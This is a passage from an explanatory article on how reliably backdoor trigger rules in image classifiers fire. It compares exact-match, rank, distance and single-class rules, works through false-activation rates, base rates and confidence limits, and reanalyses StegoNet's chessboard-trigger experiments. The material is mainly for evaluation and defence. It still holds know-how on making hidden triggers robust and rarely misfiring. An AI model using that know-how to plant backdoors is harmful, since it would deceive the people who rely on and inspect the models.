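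*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves the same kind of guarantee for the top class and connects it to changes in the picture. Suppose that changing every pixel value by at most $\delta$ can move each logit by at most $L\delta$. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. The top class then stays the same whenever

$$\delta < \frac{\text{gap between the two highest logits}}{2L}$$

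The same reasoning works for a whole order of scores if we use the smallest relevant gap instead of the top one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of this field, extends the top-class guarantee to other measures of distance. With Euclidean distance, the factor of one half becomes about 0.71. The example also fails this test, because its Euclidean distance of 0.088 is larger than 0.071.

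The single-class rule does better on these numbers because it requires only that the top class stay the same, and the top score leads by 0.20. No score moved by more than 0.07, so that lead could shrink by at most 0.14 and the top class could not change. Adding a class to an order can make the smallest gap smaller but never larger.

Gaps often become very small further down the list. Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Shadows*, give the five highest probabilities that a 200-class network produced for a photograph of an Afghan hound:

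| Rank | Class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Afghan hound | 0.43 |
| 2 | German shepherd | 0.30 |
| 3 | Llama | 0.07 |
| 4 | Golden retriever | 0.03 |
| 5 | Poodle | 0.03 |

The last two are equal after rounding, so the gap between them is at most 0.01. A rule that used all five classes would be guaranteed to hold only if no probability moved by as much as 0.005. The researchers also trained a second network with a different objective, and it ranked golden retriever above llama for the same photograph. A single-class rule for "Afghan hound" would fire on both networks, but a rank rule recorded from the first network's top four would not fire on the second.

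A rule's reliability depends on both the size of the gap and how far the network's scores move when the picture changes. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. On small photographs in ten classes, the resistant networks had much smaller gaps between the top two logits, and many of those gaps were close to zero. Yet they classified 41.5% of pictures correctly under attack, while the ordinary networks classified none correctly. The guarantee depends on the gap divided by $L$, so a network with small gaps can still be steady if its scores move little.

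### Where distance and order disagree

A distance rule is stricter than a rank rule when $\tau$ is less than $m/2$ (the half-gap condition), because every picture that satisfies the distance rule then has the recorded order too. With a larger tolerance, a picture can satisfy the distance rule without having the recorded order. At $\tau = 0.07$, the distance rule in the example would fire on scores of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, although the second and third scores have changed places.

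Distance rules and rank rules are likely to disagree when scores are close together. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) studies classifiers that first score a list of concepts in the picture and then use those scores to choose a class. When the researchers corrupted the pictures, on average fewer than two of the five highest-ranked concepts stayed in the top five. In the model whose rankings changed most, the raw scores moved by only about 0.00001. That model divides each concept's score by its usual spread, which is so small that tiny changes become large. A distance rule on the raw scores with a tolerance of 0.001 would have detected no change, while a rank rule on the rescaled scores would usually have failed.

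These are scores for concepts inside the model. The final class scores of an ordinary classifier may be less crowded, but the same thing can happen among the many classes it gives almost no probability.

### How selective an order is

Ignoring ties, four scores can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If all 24 orders were equally likely, a random benign picture would match the recorded order 1 time in 24, or 4.2% of the time.

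The stricter rule has far more possible outcomes. With ten classes, there are ten candidates for first place, nine for second, eight for third and seven for fourth, which makes 5,040 ordered lists. A random picture would match a particular list 0.02% of the time.

| Chosen classes | Orders among them | Chance of a match | Top lists from ten classes | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 10 | 10% |
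| 2 | 2 | 50% | 90 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 720 | 0.14% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 5,040 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 30,240 | 0.003% |

The camera that classifies one picture per second would have about 3,600 false activations a day at a 4.2% rate and about 17 at 0.02%.

The two versions differ more as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, there are about 994 billion possible top-four lists, but four chosen scores still have only 24 possible orders. If all classes are equally common, a single-class rule fires on about 0.1% of benign pictures. The looser rank rule would fire about 40 times as often, so comparing four scores can be less selective than checking for one top class.

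A distance rule has no fixed number of outcomes to count, but for three probabilities it can be roughly compared with a rule that checks only their order. Suppose every set of three probabilities adding up to 1 is equally likely. A tolerance of $\tau$ around the recorded values in the example then covers a share of $6\tau^2$ of all sets, as long as it is too small to reach a probability of zero. At $\tau = 0.07$, the smallest value that fits the observed scores, this share is 2.9%. The order rule covers one sixth, or 16.7%.

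### Why real pictures do not match at random

Real scores for different classes can be correlated. For example, anything that makes a picture look more like a cat also tends to make it look more like a dog, so the cat and dog scores rise and fall together.

Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers*, calculated how strongly the scores of each pair of classes were correlated. They ran 36,500 pictures through a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. When they grouped classes with similar correlations, two large blocks appeared, one for rooms and one for outdoor scenes. In a face recognition network, people who usually wear glasses had similar scores, so a pair of glasses in a picture would probably raise many of those people's scores at once.

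As a simplified example, suppose a classifier has four classes, cat, dog, car and truck, and always scores both animals above both vehicles or both vehicles above both animals. Only 8 of the 24 possible orders can then occur. If those eight are equally likely, a rule that triggers on the order "cat, dog, car, truck" fires on 12.5% of benign pictures, three times the rate expected if all 24 orders were equally likely. A rule for "cat, car, dog, truck" never fires on benign pictures because that order cannot occur.

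The actual rate depends on which pictures the network receives. As with the single-class rule, it is a sum over the classes $y$ of the benign pictures, but the event is now a match with the recorded order:

$$P(\text{fire} \mid \text{benign}) = \sum_y P(y) \; P(\text{recorded order holds} \mid y)$$

Suppose ten classes are equally common and the recorded top four are the usual top four for frogs. If 30% of frog pictures produce that exact list and no other pictures do, the rule fires on 3% of benign pictures, about 150 times the 0.02% estimated by counting possible lists. The rule cannot fire more often than a single-class rule for "frog", because every matching picture has "frog" as its top class.

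Seguin and colleagues found that ordinary networks ranked the classes more consistently across pictures of the same class than the attack-resistant networks did. An order recorded from one typical frog picture is therefore more likely to recur with another frog picture in an ordinary network.

Researchers use the same regularity to detect pictures that don't belong to any of a network's classes. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) extracts a typical ranking of all the classes for each predicted class, then trains a network to reproduce these rankings more closely. An unfamiliar picture may still get a high probability for some class, but its ranking of the other classes is unlikely to match the typical one for that class.

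For a rank rule, this suggests that the choice of trigger picture strongly affects false activations. A typical picture of a frog probably produces the same order as many other frog pictures. A picture unlike any of the classes may produce an order that benign pictures almost never have, which would make the false activation rate much lower than the rate calculated by counting. The unusual order could also help an inspector, who can look for pictures whose ranking doesn't suit their confident label.

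### Changing the network to suit the rule

Strong distortions can still change the order of the scores. The fine-tuned rank rule in *StegoNet* keeps the rank rule's condition but adjusts the network's last layer so that distorted copies of the trigger picture also produce the recorded order. That layer computes the scores for every picture, so the adjustment can also change the order for benign pictures. A false-activation rate measured on the original network therefore no longer applies.

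*PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) and *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), a study of tampered hardware, describe rules that read neurons inside the network instead of its final scores.

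## Measuring hits and false activations

Counting the possible orders of the scores gives only a rough estimate of how often a rule fires by accident. To find the actual rate, a tester runs trigger pictures and benign pictures through the network and counts the hits (true positives, TP), misses (false negatives, FN), false activations (false positives, FP) and correct non-activations (true negatives, TN).

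### The basic measures

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, or recall | $\frac{TP}{TP + FN}$ | Share of trigger pictures that set off the behaviour |
| False-activation rate | $\frac{FP}{FP + TN}$ | Share of benign pictures that set it off |
| Precision | $\frac{TP}{TP + FP}$ | Share of activations that come from trigger pictures |
| F1 | $\frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$ | Harmonic mean of precision and hit rate |
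| Clean accuracy | $\frac{\text{correctly labelled benign pictures}}{\text{all benign pictures}}$ | Share of benign pictures with the right label |

In the wrong-label setting, researchers call the hit rate the attack success rate. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, write it as follows for a backdoor with one source class:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x)) = t]$$

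Here $D$ is the set of test pictures from the source class, $T$ adds the trigger, $f$ gives the network's label and $t$ is the target class. The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A high hit rate means little on its own, since a rule that fires on every picture also fires on every picture with the trigger. A low hit rate can also mislead, because it may be above zero even when the trigger has no effect. Dey and Islam trained networks on correct labels, so the networks had no backdoor, and tested them on pictures with the trigger. The networks labelled 0.1% of trucks as deer and 6.1% of dogs as cats, rates that Dey and Islam call the clean-label floor. An attack success rate of 1% is therefore ten times the floor for trucks but well below the floor for dogs.

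Something similar seems to have happened in *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which compares eight backdoor attacks. One attack adds a small module to the network that recognises the trigger and overwrites the label. With a trigger that was 80% transparent, its success rate was 10.3% on a dataset with ten classes and 1.0% on one with 100. A trigger that does nothing would have almost exactly the same success rates if the test included pictures of the target class.

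The false-activation rate is an average over the benign pictures the tester chose. A rate of 0.5% could mean that one picture in 200 sets off the rule more or less at random, or that half the pictures of people in headbands do and no others do. Separate measures, such as the look-alike rate, the suspicion rate and the exclusivity score, cover pictures that resemble the trigger or that the attacker did not mean to affect.

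Precision doesn't count misses, so a rule that fires on one trigger picture in 100 and on no benign pictures has a precision of 1. F1 is high only if precision and hit rate are both high, but a low F1 doesn't show whether misses or false activations lowered it. Clean accuracy shows how often the network gives benign pictures the wrong label, but not how often that wrong label is the target class.

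Papers on defences can add to the confusion. Abbasi et al. and Pang et al. both use "true positive rate" and "false positive rate" for tools that try to detect trigger inputs. A false positive rate of 2% then means the tool wrongly flags 2% of clean pictures, but the backdoor itself may respond to far more or far fewer of them.

### Two excellent scores and many false activations

Abbasi and colleagues list clean accuracy and attack success rate among the most common measures of an attack. Pang and colleagues consider it insufficient to report only attack success rate and the drop in clean accuracy, because these don't show how much of one an attacker can trade for the other. They add four more measures, including the network's average confidence on trigger pictures and on clean ones. None of their six measures counts false activations.

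In the separate-action setting, hit rate and clean accuracy can both be nearly perfect even when the rule often fires on benign pictures. For example, a single-class rule may hit every trigger picture in a network with 99% clean accuracy, but with ten equally common classes it also fires on about 10% of benign pictures. Clean accuracy doesn't reflect these false activations because the network labels nearly all of those pictures correctly.

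The pair is more informative in the wrong-label setting, where false activations are classification errors. If clean accuracy is 99%, at most 1% of the tested benign pictures can be false activations, but this limit applies only to pictures like those in the test.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* describes face recognition networks in which a bandana was the trigger. In one type of network, clean accuracy was 100% and the attack success rate was 98%. The researchers then photographed people wearing 26 other accessories, and more than half of the accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. The clean accuracy figure, though correct, was of little use for predicting these false activations.

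Clean accuracy may fall only slightly even when the test set contains such objects in realistic numbers. Suppose that 1% of benign pictures show a similar accessory and that half of these get the target label. Clean accuracy then falls by 0.5 percentage points, which a buyer could easily overlook. At that rate, the camera that classifies one picture per second would have about 430 false activations a day.

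The drop in clean accuracy can also be zero even when a backdoor has changed many answers. If the backdoored network corrects the original's mistakes on 1% of pictures and gives the target label to another 1% that the original got right, the two networks have the same accuracy. Shin found a similar cancellation when the same model ran on different chips. A tester who has both networks can find the changed answers by comparing them picture by picture. Reese and colleagues call trigger-free pictures "side-effect inputs" if the backdoored and benign networks give different outputs for them. Not all of these are false activations, since the new label may not be the target.

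### The swapped names in StegoNet

*StegoNet* treats trigger pictures as positive samples and benign pictures as negative samples, which is the usual choice. It then gives the two kinds of error each other's names:

| What happens | Usual name | Name in *StegoNet* |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger picture sets off the behaviour | True positive | True positive |
| A trigger picture fails to set it off | False negative | False positive |
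| A benign picture sets it off | False positive | False negative |

The paper criticizes the single-class trigger for "False Negative errors", by which it means activations by benign pictures of the same class. The term would normally mean triggers that fail, so the criticism is easy to misread.

F1 is the same under both sets of names, because $FP$ and $FN$ enter the formula only as a sum:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FN + FP}$$

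Swapping the names of false positives and false negatives does change precision and recall. $TP/(TP + FP)$ becomes hits divided by the sum of hits and misses, which is the hit rate, and the formula for recall gives the precision. For a rule with 100 hits, no misses and 100 false activations, the usual precision is 0.5 and the usual recall is 1. Under the definitions in *StegoNet*, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. *StegoNet* compares its trigger rules using F1, so the swap doesn't affect the comparison, but anyone who uses its definitions of precision and recall elsewhere will get the two the wrong way round.

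### How the class ratio changes the score

The same rule makes a useful worked example. Suppose a tester uses 100 trigger pictures and 1,000 benign ones, which is the ratio in *StegoNet*. The rule fires on all the trigger pictures and on 100 of the benign ones, as a single-class rule would with ten equally common classes and a network that recognised every trigger picture. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{100}{100 + 100} = 0.5 \qquad F_1 = \frac{200}{200 + 100 + 0} \approx 0.67$$

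Other rules tested on the same 1,100 pictures show what F1 does well and badly:

| Rule | Hits | False activations | Precision | F1 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 91% |
| Hits half the triggers, never misfires | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 95% |
| Fires on everything | 100 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 9% |
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 91% |

*StegoNet* justifies F1 as a fair measure when benign pictures far outnumber trigger pictures, and the worked example partly supports this. The rule in the example is correct no more often than a rule that never fires, but its F1 is clearly higher. However, F1 also gives the same score to a rule that misses half its triggers and to one that misfires on a tenth of benign pictures, although the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker or an inspector. A score of 0.17 deserves no credit here,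 because a rule that fires on every picture would get it too.

The larger problem is that F1 depends on the ratio the tester happened to choose. If $\pi$ is the share of trigger pictures among all pictures, $h$ the hit rate and $a$ the false-activation rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1 - \pi)\,a}$$

The rule in the worked example has $h = 1$ and $a = 0.1$. Keeping both fixed and changing only the ratio gives very different scores:

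| Share of trigger pictures | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 11 (the worked example) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 101 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

In the last row, a million pictures would include 100 trigger pictures and 999,900 benign ones. The rule fires on all 100 and on 99,990 of the benign ones, so about one activation in 1,000 is a hit. Trigger pictures may be even rarer than one in 10,000 if somebody shows the trigger to a camera only once.

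People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

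Axelsson then applies the formula to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. The example assumes 100,000 events a day, two of which are real intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means only about two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

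If a trigger rule hits every trigger, half of its activations are hits when $a$ is about equal to $\pi$. With one trigger picture in 10,000, a false-activation rate of 0.01% would give a precision of 0.5. A single-class rule for one of ten equally common classes has a false-activation rate of about 10%, which is 1,000 times that rate.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues (2020) list this fallacy among ten common mistakes. Their example is a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. With 100 negative cases for each positive one, it produces 100 false positives for every 99 true ones. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still covers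 both mistakes in its advice to researchers.

Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall for rare events, but they warn that both can mislead if the test set contains too many positives. For that case they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also takes correct non-activations into account:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

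The coefficient doesn't solve the problem here. It is 0.67 in the worked example but falls to 0.03 with one trigger picture in 10,000. A single score calculated from an unrealistic mix of pictures can't show how a rule would perform on a realistic mix.

The hit rate and the false-activation rate don't depend on the share of trigger pictures in the test, because each is calculated from only one group of pictures. A tester who publishes both rates, with the counts behind them, lets readers calculate the precision for whatever share of trigger pictures they consider realistic. The benign pictures must still be typical of those the network will receive.

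### When a test finds no false activations

When precision depends heavily on a small false-activation rate, the tester has to measure that rate accurately, but false activations this rare may not occur in the test at all. If the rule doesn't fire on any of 1,000 benign pictures, the best single estimate of the rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher.

If the true rate is $p$ and the pictures are independent, the chance of seeing no false activations in $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

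$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 pictures, the limit is about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

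A rate of 0.3% would mean about 260 false activations a day for the camera that classifies one picture per second. To be 95% confident that the average is below one a day, a tester would need to run about 259,000 independent benign pictures with no activation. The rule also applies to misses, so if all 100 trigger pictures are hits, the true hit rate could still be as low as 97%.

When there are some false activations, the usual 95% confidence interval for a rate $p$ is roughly

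$$p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 false activations in 1,000 pictures, this interval is 8% to 12%. The method works poorly when the count is very small, and a count of zero gives an interval of zero width. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to testing systems that recognise people by their faces or fingerprints, also gives a "rule of 30" for planning. A tester who sees at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials give 90% confidence that the true rate is between 0.7% and 1.3%. Measuring a false-activation rate of 0.1% this well takes about 30,000 benign pictures, far more than the 1,000 in *StegoNet*.

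### Frames of one video and photographs of a few people

All these calculations assume that the pictures are independent, but often they aren't. Neighbouring video frames, for example, are nearly identical. If a rule doesn't fire on the first, it probably won't fire on the second, so the second adds little evidence.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a common approximation for how many independent samples a set of $N$ related ones is worth:

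$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of samples per group, such as frames per video or pictures per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between samples in the same group. Every sample counts in full if $\rho$ is 0, and each group counts as one sample if $\rho$ is 1. In the paper's example, 600 short stretches of brain recordings, with 20 from each recording and a correlation of 0.6, are worth about 48 independent samples. The correlation is rarely known, so according to the paper, the number of groups is a safer guide for drawing conclusions about new people.

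Suppose that the 1,000 benign pictures are 100 frames from each of ten videos, with a correlation of 0.5 within each video. They then provide about as much information as 20 independent pictures. If none of them sets off the rule, the upper 95% limit is about 14%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent pictures. The 14% is only a rough figure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers the same problem in tests of language models, notes that putting the reduced number into the formula is a shortcut. But correlation within groups certainly raises the limit, because it makes a result of zero more likely.

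As an extreme example, suppose 10% of all videos show a frog throughout, and a rule for "frog" fires on every frame of those videos and on nothing else. The true false-activation rate is 10%. If a tester takes 1,000 frames from ten videos, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that none of the videos shows a frog and the tester sees no false activations. With 1,000 frames from 1,000 different videos, that chance is practically zero.

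If exactly one of the ten videos does show a frog, the tester counts 100 false activations in 1,000 frames. The ordinary formula gives a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, of 0.95 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error instead, which adds the products of deviations within each group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

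Here $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if frame $i$ of video $c$ sets off the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and $\bar{s}$ is the average, 0.1. The standard error is then 9.5 percentage points, ten times the ordinary figure. The data are consistent with any rate from almost zero to nearly 30%, rather than only 8% to 12%. Ten videos are also too few for the formula to be reliable, and if there are no false activations, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is zero too.

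Photographs of a few people raise the same difficulty. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* warns that ten samples from each of 100 people give less certainty than one sample from each of 1,000, since some people have higher error rates than others. The physical backdoor study described above collected 535 clean photographs of ten volunteers and kept a fifth of them, about 107, for testing. If those test photographs were independent, 100% accuracy would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 2.8%. For predicting results on other people, the effective sample size is closer to ten, which puts the limit at about 26%.

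All 100 trigger pictures in *StegoNet* are altered versions of one chessboard picture. They can show how well the rules work when that picture is altered, but they contain only one example of a trigger.

### Thresholds and curves

Some rules have a setting that the tester can adjust, such as the tolerance $\tau$ in a distance rule or the minimum confidence in a single-class rule. Each value of the setting gives its own hit rate and false-activation rate. In this invented example, a tester tries three tolerances on 100 trigger pictures and 1,000 benign ones:

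| Tolerance | Hit rate | False-activation rate | F1 | Precision with 1 trigger picture in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40% | 0% | 0.57 | Unknown |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.2% | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 95% | 5% | 0.78 | 0.002 |

A wider tolerance can only add activations, so both rates rise or stay the same. A tolerance of 0.05 gives the best F1, but that depends on the mix of pictures in the test. With rare triggers, 96% of the activations at that tolerance would be false. The strictest setting might be much better, but 1,000 benign pictures are too few to tell. Its actual false-activation rate could be anywhere up to 0.3%, so its precision could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.

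Testers therefore try many settings and plot the results as a curve. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has the false-activation rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A good rule's curve rises steeply at the left edge, where there are few false activations. A detection error trade-off (DET) curve shows the miss rate instead of the hit rate, often on logarithmic axes that make it easier to distinguish the low false-activation rates that matter for rare triggers, such as 0.01% and 0.1%.

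A precision-recall curve plots precision against hit rate. Arp and colleagues plot one set of scores as both a ROC curve and a precision-recall curve, with 100 negative cases for every positive one. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the precision-recall curve shows that the detector would be impractical for many security tasks. A precision-recall curve is realistic only if the test data has a realistic class ratio. The area under the ROC curve, a popular summary, averages over all false positive rates, including useless ones such as 50%. Arp and colleagues suggest calculating it only up to the highest false positive rate that would be tolerable in practice.

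A curve shows the results possible at different settings, but someone has to choose one setting before using the rule. Choosing it on the test pictures makes the result look better than it is, because the setting is then fitted to chance features of those pictures. Arp and colleagues recommend choosing it on a separate set. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies fingerprint and face recognition under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which require the vendor to fix the threshold for the whole test. The laboratory reports false accepts and false rejects at the same threshold, or plots the two against each other. A system passes only if the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, not just the measured rate, is below the limit.

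The pictures used to choose the threshold can also be related to one another. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) simulates a tester who sets the threshold so that about 10% of 200 scores, in 50 groups of four, lie above it. The true rate typically differs from the intended one by about 2.1 percentage points if all the scores are independent, and by about 4.1 points if the four scores in each group are identical, since the 200 scores then provide only as much information as 50 independent ones.

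When scores in the same group are partly correlated, the loss is smaller than their correlation suggests. With a correlation of 0.6, the usual formula gives 200 scores the same weight as about 71 independent ones, but the simulated threshold was about as accurate as one based on 102 independent scores. The accuracy depends on how often scores in the same group exceed the threshold together, and for high thresholds this correlation is weaker than that of the scores themselves.

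Exact-match, rank and plain single-class rules have no threshold, so each gives a single point on the plot. A tester can still compare them with a distance rule. If a rank rule's point lies above the distance rule's ROC curve, it hits more triggers than the distance rule at the same false-activation rate.

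## Comparing four trigger rules on distorted images

In *StegoNet*, Liu and colleagues tested four rules on the same pictures: exact match, the rank rule, the fine-tuned rank rule and the single-class rule. No replication seems to have been published, so most of what we know about how these rules compare comes from this one experiment.

The researchers tested the rules on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using a ten-class problem. The trigger was a picture of a chessboard, which they distorted in several ways, at 25 levels of strength, to imitate the variation in camera pictures. They used 100 distorted chessboards as trigger inputs and 1,000 ordinary pictures from ten ImageNet classes as benign inputs. Exact match and the two rank rules each used four of the ten output scores. For every rule and level, they calculated F1, which combines precision and hit rate.

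| Rule | F1 at weaker distortion | F1 at stronger distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned rank rule | About 1 | About 1 |
| Rank rule | About 1 (level 10) | About 0.2 (level 25) |
| Single-class rule | Steady and "very low" | Steady and "very low" |
| Exact match | 0.64 | About 0.1 |

The rules appear here in the researchers' own order, from most to least reliable. The text gives no number for the single-class rule.

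It is also unclear whether there were 100 distorted chessboards at each level or 100 in total, which would leave only four per level. The score of 0.64 suggests 100 per level, so the calculations below assume that number. With four trigger pictures, no combination of hits and false activations gives 0.64, and the nearest scores are 0.62 and 0.67. With 100, a rule that activates on 47 of them and has no false activations scores 0.64.

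### From F1 back to hits and false activations

Liu and colleagues did not publish the two error rates separately, but we can infer much about them from the scores. They seem to have used the same undistorted benign pictures at every distortion level. If so, each rule's number of false activations does not change, and its F1 can fall only because it misses more triggers.

With $H$ hits among 100 trigger pictures and $B$ false activations, there are $100 - H$ misses, and F1 becomes

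$$F_1 = \frac{2H}{H + 100 + B}$$

Taking "about 1" to mean at least 0.95, and assuming that exact match never fires on a benign picture, the scores translate as follows:

| Rule and distortion | F1 | Hits out of 100 | False activations out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, weaker | 0.64 | 47 | 0 (assumed) |
| Exact match, stronger | 0.1 | 5 | 0 (assumed) |
| Rank rule, level 10 | About 1 | At least 91 | At most 10 |
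| Rank rule, level 25 | 0.2 | 11 or 12 | At most 10 |
| Fine-tuned rank rule, all levels | About 1 | At least 91 | At most 10 |

The lowest exact-match score, which the researchers describe as equivalent to a "random guess", would come from five hits and no false activations. A rule that fired at random on a tenth of all pictures would get the same F1 with about 10 hits and 100 false activations, so only one in 11 of its activations would be genuine. An inspector would soon notice the random rule but would hardly ever see exact match fire by accident.

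The 47 hits at weaker distortion are harder to explain, since almost any change to the picture should change the scores slightly. Perhaps some of the weakest distortions did not change the picture, or the software rounded the scores before comparing them. A half turn would also leave the picture unchanged if it was a plain eight-by-eight board of squares.

The rank rule's good F1 at level 10 helps settle whether the four chosen scores also had to be the network's four highest. If the rule only compared the four with one another, and all 24 orders were equally likely, it would fire on about 42 of the 1,000 benign pictures. Its F1 could then not exceed 0.83, even if it detected every trigger. So either the four scores had to be the highest, or few benign pictures produced the chessboard's order.

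At level 25, the rank rule probably missed almost 90% of triggers, while the fine-tuned version missed at most 9%. Fine-tuning could have added no more than about ten false activations in this test, because the F1 score would otherwise have been lower.

Ten false activations in 1,000 would still be too many in practical use. If only one picture in 10,000 contained the trigger, about 1% of activations would be correct, despite an F1 of 0.95 in the test.

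### The single-class score

With benign pictures spread evenly over the ten classes and every trigger hit, a single-class rule should have about 100 false activations and an F1 of 0.67, as in the earlier worked example. That is well below 1, but "very low" is a strong description of it, so the actual score may have been lower. More false activations, fewer hits or both would explain the difference:

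| False activations out of 1,000 | F1 with 100 hits | F1 with 50 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Liu and colleagues report that the score stays steady across distortion levels, and they blame benign pictures of the same class. Misses alone are an unlikely explanation, because if distortion pushed chessboards out of the chosen class, stronger distortion should push out more of them and lower the score.

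The number of false activations could exceed 100 if the researchers took more than a tenth of their benign pictures from the chosen class. The network might also have assigned many pictures from other classes to it. If a chessboard doesn't belong to any of the ten classes, the network had to assign it to one anyway, perhaps one where it also puts other pictures it can't place. But a score of 0.33 with every trigger hit would require 400 false activations, four times the expected number. The score may also have been close to 0.67 and only looked very low beside scores near 1.

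The researchers' ranking can't hold at every distortion level. The single-class rule's steady score would have to be above 0.64 to beat exact match at every level and below about 0.2 to lose to the rank rule at every level, so at least one of these comparisons must reverse as the distortion grows. If the score was near 0.67, the single-class rule beat the plain rank rule at the strongest distortions. The rank rule would still have had far fewer false activations, but it would have missed most of its triggers.

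### The camera trial

The researchers also printed the chessboard and showed it to the camera of a small Nvidia computer. They varied the camera angle, the picture's rotation, the distance and the brightness.

Exact match did not work at all because the scores kept changing. It had worked in a separate demonstration with what *StegoNet* calls ideal test data, so the rule can fire, and the failure came from the camera pictures. The rank rule worked with small changes, and the fine-tuned version worked better with large ones. These results agree with the simulated test, except that exact match seems to have fired on 47% of the weakly distorted chessboards there.

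The trial supports the claim that exact match is impractical for photographed objects. It provides little evidence of how good the rank rules are, because Liu and colleagues do not report the number of photographs, hits or misses, or how often the rules fired when the camera pointed at something other than the chessboard.

Converting a network to run with different software can break an exact-match rule, as can differences between phones and chips. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), researchers converted five trained networks this way. Running an original network twice gave logits that were identical to the last bit. After 34 conversions at full 32-bit precision, all decisions on the test data stayed the same, but some logits differed by up to 0.0045. Differences of this size would not affect a rank rule if neighbouring scores were more than 0.009 apart.

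### Keeping the top class and keeping the order

The rank rule's decline is unsurprising given other measurements of AlexNet. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) changed ordinary ImageNet pictures in small steps, for instance by tilting them slightly further in each frame. They measured how often the top class changed between frames and how much the list of the five highest-ranked classes changed. A swap between neighbours within the list adds 2 to the second measure, and a swap between fifth and sixth place adds 1.

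Four of Hendrycks and Dietterich's changes closely match the camera trial. The table compares AlexNet with ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network. The ResNet-50 values are AlexNet's results multiplied by the relative scores they report.

| Change between frames | Top class changes, AlexNet | Top class changes, ResNet-50 | Top-five change, AlexNet | Top-five change, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
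| Brightness | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Tilt | 7.1% | 4.0% | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 6.8% | 2.95 | 2.15 |
| Scale | 23.5% | 11.3% | 4.48 | 3.00 |

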